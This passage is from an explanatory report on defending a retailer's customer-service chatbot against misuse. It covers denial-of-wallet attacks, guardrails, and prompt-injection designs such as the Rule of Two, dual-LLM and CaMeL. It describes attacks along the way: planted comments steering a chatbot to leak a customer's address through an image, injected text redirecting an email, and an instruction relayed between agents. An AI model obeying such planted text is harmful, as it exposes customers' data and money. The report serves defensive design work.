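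Hatagale's *What is a denial of wallet attack?* explains that such an attack can cause an unsustainable bill or make the chatbot reach its usage limits and work poorly for real customers. The retailer can partly choose between these outcomes by deciding whether to set a monthly spending cap. A cap limits the bill, but an attacker who uses it up shuts the chatbot down for everyone until the next month.

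Other limits also affect honest customers. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article from the trade publication CIO.com, warns that every way of preventing this misuse has drawbacks and may undermine the business case for the chatbot. If the retailer allowed only ten messages per conversation, for example, it would cut off a customer equipping a whole kitchen. It is unclear how often anyone attacks a shop this way, and the best-known case, at Chipotle, barely changed the company's costs.

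### Widening the two controls

The team can reply, as it did about Chipotle's bot, that its two controls can cover more kinds of harm. It could count a check for false answers as a guardrail and a deliberately expensive conversation as unauthorized use. The table shows what information the broader controls would need.

| Case | Widened control | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| bunq's assistant | A guardrail that blocks replies an outsider has influenced | The source of each sentence |
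| Air Canada's chatbot | A guardrail that blocks false answers | The airline's actual policy |
| Lenovo's chatbot | A guardrail that removes anything a browser would run | Which program will display the reply |
| An expensive conversation | Authorization for genuine customers only | Why the visitor is asking |

The team is right about Lenovo. The website's programmers know that a browser will display the reply, so they can use ordinary code to convert it to plain text, whatever it contains. That code can even count as a guardrail, because it changes the model's output.

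The source of a sentence in the model's answer is much harder to determine. When the retailer's software assembles Dana's prompt, it can record which passage is a stranger's comment, but the sentences the model then writes have no label showing which passages influenced them. The false returns address might even pass a grounding check, because the comment on the help page supports it.

Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant* also recommends monitoring for unusual behavior, such as a reply that contains an outside link or omits information the assistant would normally show. This might have caught the phishing message at bunq. A wrong address in an otherwise ordinary answer about kettles would be harder to notice.

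A grounding check could have helped Air Canada, since the correct policy was one click away. But if a policy page is out of date, the check will approve a wrong answer that matches it. If the page doesn't cover the question, the check can only block unsupported answers, including correct ones.

Aesthetify tried a simpler fix. It told its chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppresses the word in replies. The court took the ease of this fix as evidence that the company could control its chatbot. But Aesthetify had advertised that some of its current and former doctors were qualified specialists, so the filter would also suppress true statements about them.

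A visitor's purpose is the hardest thing to establish. Limits on messages and spending apply regardless of purpose, so they can cap the cost of an attack but also affect honest customers. The Hamm court left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. A guardrail meant to stop people from deliberately drawing promises out of the chatbot would have to distinguish them from customers who had misunderstood the returns policy.

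The CMA advises businesses that use AI agents for refunds to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's conversations and decisions. A reviewer might notice a customer who repeatedly reports cracked kettles, but only from the customer's history, after the business has paid several refunds.

Widening the controls makes premise 4 more plausible but premises 1 and 2 harder to satisfy. To satisfy premise 2, the guardrail would now have to detect lies and honest mistakes as well as forbidden text, even when a dishonest refund request matches Dana's word for word.

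## Designs that limit what a deceived chatbot can do

Even if the team widens its two controls, it is still trying to prevent misuse of the chatbot. It could instead assume that a stranger will sometimes deceive the model, and design the rest of the system so that this does little harm. It would then matter much less that adaptive attackers can get past most detectors.

### The worst an attacker could do with the tools

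David C argues that if a model can call a tool, the impact of a prompt injection is the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to that tool. A team can therefore leave the model out of its analysis and work out what an attacker could do by making the tool calls directly.

At the retailer, the lookup tool checks that an order's account number matches the account in use, so an attacker could read only the orders on that account. The refund tool still checks only the amount, so he could refund up to $50 on every order in the database. For 20,000 recent orders, that would cost the shop up to $1 million. The team then has to work out what the stranger who left a comment could do. If the comment deceives the chatbot in Dana's session, he could have it look up her address and leak it through an image.

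OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses a similar measure called the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an AI agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A powerful tool can have a small maximum effect if a person must approve the action or a rule in code must allow it. Reading is harder to contain this way. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read a private record, requiring approval for an outgoing message doesn't undo that, and the contents may still get out by another path.

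### Privileges that depend on who wrote the text

David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company wouldn't let random outsiders use its internal tools, so a model that reads email from them shouldn't have access to those tools either.

This design goes further than the usual fix for a confused deputy, which is to pass on the requester's identity. In the test at the bank bunq, the assistant would have lost the customer's privileges as soon as it read the stranger's payment description.

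Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how software can enforce much the same idea. It labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from two pieces takes the more restrictive label:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), where T ⊔ U = U

Before a consequential tool call, the software checks whether the model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, is still labeled T (trusted). A single comment from a stranger in Dana's prompt changes the label for the whole context to U (untrusted). The software then blocks the refund or asks a person to approve it.

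Applied literally, this rule would severely limit many chatbots, because so much useful text comes from outsiders. It can also take effect too late. If the model has already looked up Dana's address when the comment arrives, taking away the lookup tool won't protect the address, so the software also has to block the ways the model could send it out.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler rule, based partly on Willison's warning about private data, outside text and a way out. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

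- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's condition that the agent can send data out, because it also includes actions such as refunds.

The retailer's chatbot has all three abilities. Meta's closest example is a public travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. Meta would keep both of those abilities and restrict the third by requiring the user to confirm every booking or payment and by letting the assistant open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself.

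The retailer could also split its chatbot into two sessions. Visitors with general questions would get a chatbot that reads the comments but has no order tools. When Dana asked for a refund, the software would start a new session that includes her orders but not the comments or the earlier conversation.

In that second session, only Dana's messages could be hostile. She has little reason to harm herself, but she might want to cheat the shop, so the shop still needs its limits on refunds. The rule also applies equally to refunding $34 and handing over an account, because both change something. A team that follows the rule still has to work out the worst case for each tool.

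### Six ways to separate outside text from decisions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They therefore describe six designs for more limited agents, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

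The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model reads the customer's message and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to her last order. It never reads what the action returns, so a comment in those results can't influence it, but it also can't answer questions about the order.

A plan-then-execute agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any of their results. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to his boss, it plans to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body.

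In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each document. Each copy has no dangerous tools and may return only something simple, such as whether the document is an invoice. The software then combines the answers. Someone who plants text in one document can at worst get that document miscounted.

Willison's 2023 dual-LLM design is more general. A privileged model reads the user's request and calls the tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores the address under a placeholder name. The privileged model can use the placeholder in a tool call, and the software fills in the real address only when the call runs. The code-then-execute design extends this design by having the privileged model write a complete program in advance.

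The last design, context minimization, removes the user's message from the prompt before the model writes its reply. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the user's message, and the model writes its reply from the search results and the remaining prompt, which no longer includes the attempt to get a discount.

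In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the action selector and context minimization for a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They consider planted text a low risk there, but they assume the chatbot doesn't search product reviews.

They also warn that an attacker may trick a customer into pasting a malicious message, which could make the chatbot look up her data and put it into a link. So leaving out the comments would not make everything in Dana's session trustworthy.

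### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a code-then-execute system. It fixes a weakness in the dual-LLM design that Willison, who invented the design, acknowledges was new to him in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to, and an instruction planted in them can make it return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan as intended but sends the document to the attacker.

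In CaMeL, the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. At that point it has read only trusted text, such as the request and the tool descriptions. Software called an interpreter then runs the program. When a step fetches the notes, the interpreter tags them with their source and who may read them. When the quarantined model extracts an address from the notes, the address gets the same tags.

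Before sending the document, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that inspects the tags and allows or denies the call. One policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts. For any other address, the software can ask the user first.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection that comes from fixing the program in advance "control-flow integrity". Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a tool call. The values inside the calls, such as Bob's address, are safe only if the policies cover them.

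The tags also record where an answer came from, which a guardrail normally can't determine. However, they don't distinguish between parts of an answer. If the quarantined model writes an answer from a help page that includes a stranger's comment, the whole answer is tagged as coming partly from the stranger.

CaMeL is designed for honest users, so it suits a personal assistant better than a public chatbot. It could protect Dana from the stranger's comment, but only the access checks and the limits in the payment code would protect the shop from a dishonest customer.

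### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In most independent tests, CaMeL has stopped nearly every attack but has also failed to complete many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace in which Nasr and colleagues broke the detectors. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the model keep choosing its next step as results come in, completed 59.

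Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies. Some attacks succeeded without the policies, but none did with them. However, the policies were so strict that they made many of the tasks impossible, and CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs with each of two models, about half as many as without the policies.

CaMeL may stop some attacks because its agent does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 runs in which CaMeL stopped the attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of those runs, the agent made at most two usable tool calls before stopping. The model often failed to write the complete program that CaMeL needs.

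A model that programs better should lose less task success under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success on a set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. At the other extreme, *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL called a very small model 30 times on one task without ever running a tool.

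CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. At those ratios, a task that takes 32,000 tokens without a defense would take about 90,000 with CaMeL. At $1 per million tokens, the cost would rise from about 3 cents to 9. A shop could afford that for a refund but might not want to pay it for every question about opening hours.

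On test scores alone, a filter can look like a better choice than CaMeL. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5% of the attacks but kept task completion at 90%.

Those attacks did not adapt to the defenses, though, so the test hardly shows one of CaMeL's advantages. An attacker can get a message past a filter by rewording it, but can't change CaMeL's plan that way, because the model that writes the plan never reads the message. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried, but they warn against concluding that it would resist attackers who adapt.

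In contrast to the other results, *INFUSE* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style control barely changed the success rate of attacks on agents that use a computer's command line. The researchers tested their own adaptation of the design for that setting, and they limit their conclusion to it.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The agent that read the database came across a planted instruction, which had no effect on its program. A coordinating agent then put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its program emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

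Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. A retailer whose chatbot passed refund requests to a separate payment agent would need the same separation between instructions and data.

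*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs. In one of the paper's examples, a security team requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval request only when it reached that step, perhaps after long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT detects the problem in advance and describes it to the model, which can then correct the program.

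Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, that can explicitly mark a particular piece of outside data as acceptable. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its own policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking sources could block that attack only by banning payments based on any such file, including the genuine one.

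### The retailer's chatbot, rebuilt

The retailer doesn't need all of CaMeL, because its chatbot has only a few tools, each with a fixed function. The team can limit each tool with ordinary code.

The refund tool would take the customer number from Dana's login, never from the chat. The payment code would allow one refund of at most $50 per delivered order, and send the money only to the card used to pay for it. It would also stop after paying out $500 in a day and send further requests to staff. OpenAI recommends placing a limit as close as possible to the effect it restricts, and gives payment thresholds as an example.

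Dana would confirm the refund outside the chat. Ordinary code would take the details from the order record and open a box on the page that reads "Refund $34 for your kettle to the card ending 4412?" The model could not write the text in the box or press the button. OpenAI similarly advises showing the person who approves an action what it changes and where it goes, not just the name of a familiar service.

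Replies would appear as plain text, without images. To include a link, the model would choose from a list of the retailer's own pages, and the software would insert the address. The comments would be available only in chats without order tools.

The table compares the worst cases before and after these changes.

| What the attacker misuses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool | Up to $50 on every order in the database, or $1 million for 20,000 orders | Up to $50 per delivered order on his own account, and $500 a day for the whole shop |
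| Dana's permissions, through a planted comment | Her address reaches an outside server | The comment never reaches a chat that can look up her orders |
| Links in replies | A fake payment page | The wrong page of the retailer's own site |
| The wording of replies | An invented policy or a false returns address | The same |

With a daily limit of $500, even an attack that nobody noticed for a month would cost about $15,000. The limit creates a small new weakness, because someone who used it up would leave honest customers waiting for staff.

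Logging should help the team notice an attack much sooner. David C advises operators to learn what normal use looks like and log enough to recognize unusual use, possibly including the model's full input and output. In the rebuilt chatbot, a failed refund call usually means that the model named an order that isn't on the customer's account or tried to exceed a limit. One failure may come from a customer mistyping an order number, but twenty in an hour would justify switching off the refund tool while someone investigates.

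OpenAI's list of what to record includes who started the task, which tool the agent called, what the software decided and what actually changed. These records let staff tell whether a refund was blocked or completed. OpenAI also advises leaving out private content where possible, because the logs can leak. Staff need to be able to stop the agent and cancel its logins separately, because a login may remain valid after the agent stops.

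### Writing the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain the security policies that determine what each tool may do. Willison, who quotes this passage, is wary of the requirement because, after two decades of work on application security, he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud.

The burden is smaller for the retailer, since its programmers would write the policies once for a handful of tools and customers would never deal with them. But even a careful policy can miss something. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, so every check would let it renew the subscription, even though nobody had authorized it to commit the company to a contract. To prevent this, the policy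 has to cover the purpose of the task as well as the payment.

### Approving without reading

Approval is only useful if the person reads what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta expects some users to confirm a warning blindly. Even experts make similar mistakes, and Willison gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

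Kolluri and colleagues think that designs like CaMeL can help by reducing how often an agent asks for approval. Such designs have lowered task completion by up to 30% in tests, but the researchers consider the comparison with undefended agents unfair because those agents were allowed to act without approval. In practice, many agents ask for approval before every consequential action, while an agent that tracks its sources needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

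The researchers' own agent, PRUDENTIA, asked for approval up to 1.9 times less often than FIDES, an earlier system that tracks sources, partly because it can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, but one careless click then covers everything in the email. The researchers counted requests for approval and assumed that people would grant them, so the results don't show whether people who are asked less often read more carefully.

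The retailer would ask Dana to confirm one refund that she requested a minute earlier, and she knows the amount. She is much more likely to notice a mistake than an office worker who approves actions all day.

### False answers and faulty limits

None of these limits ensures that the chatbot's answers are true. Meta states that the Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in a reply or an agent's own errors. One attack in *CapLite* only asked the agent to include a certain sentence in its final answer. The system carried out no unauthorized action, but the planted text still affected the answer. At the retailer, a visitor with a general question could still receive the false returns address from a comment. The logs would show nothing unusual, because no tool call would fail. The team could prevent this harm by keeping comments out of what the chatbot reads, but the model could still invent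 a returns policy.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode has the same gap. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outside connections. OpenAI first offered it to businesses in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages in this mode, and its agent mode and deep research feature are off. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because it limits the last step of a data theft. The help page he quotes says that text planted in a file or a stored page can still make an answer less accurate.

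OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent data theft. It says data might still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

Garby and colleagues found such gaps in CaMeL. In one, a program stores whether a bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL tags the stored answer as secret only if the program changes it during the run. An unchanged answer still reveals something about the balance, but because it has no tag, a later step may email it to anyone. A stranger would have trouble exploiting this because he can't write the program. Programmers can also repair a gap like this one, which they can't do for a model's general tendency to follow planted text.

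### What is left for the guardrail

The guardrail is still useful in the rebuilt chatbot, mainly for judging text that ordinary code can't. It can block abuse, dangerous advice and requests unrelated to the shop, such as programming help. It can stop crude injections before they use up computing time, and its alarms can help staff decide which conversations to read. OpenAI would also let it inform decisions about actions, but advises companies never to rely on such a check alone to stop anything that must not happen automatically. For example, the guardrail could flag a suspicious refund request for staff while the payment code enforced the limit.

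With these limits, the retailer still faces some risk, but probably an acceptable amount. It could lose up to $500 in a day, and it would sometimes have to honor or correct something the chatbot made up.

David C advises operators who cannot accept the remaining risk that an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job. The clearest case is a chatbot that decides who owns an account, as Meta's support assistant in effect did for some Instagram users. If the retailer wants to offer password resets, it can use an ordinary web form.
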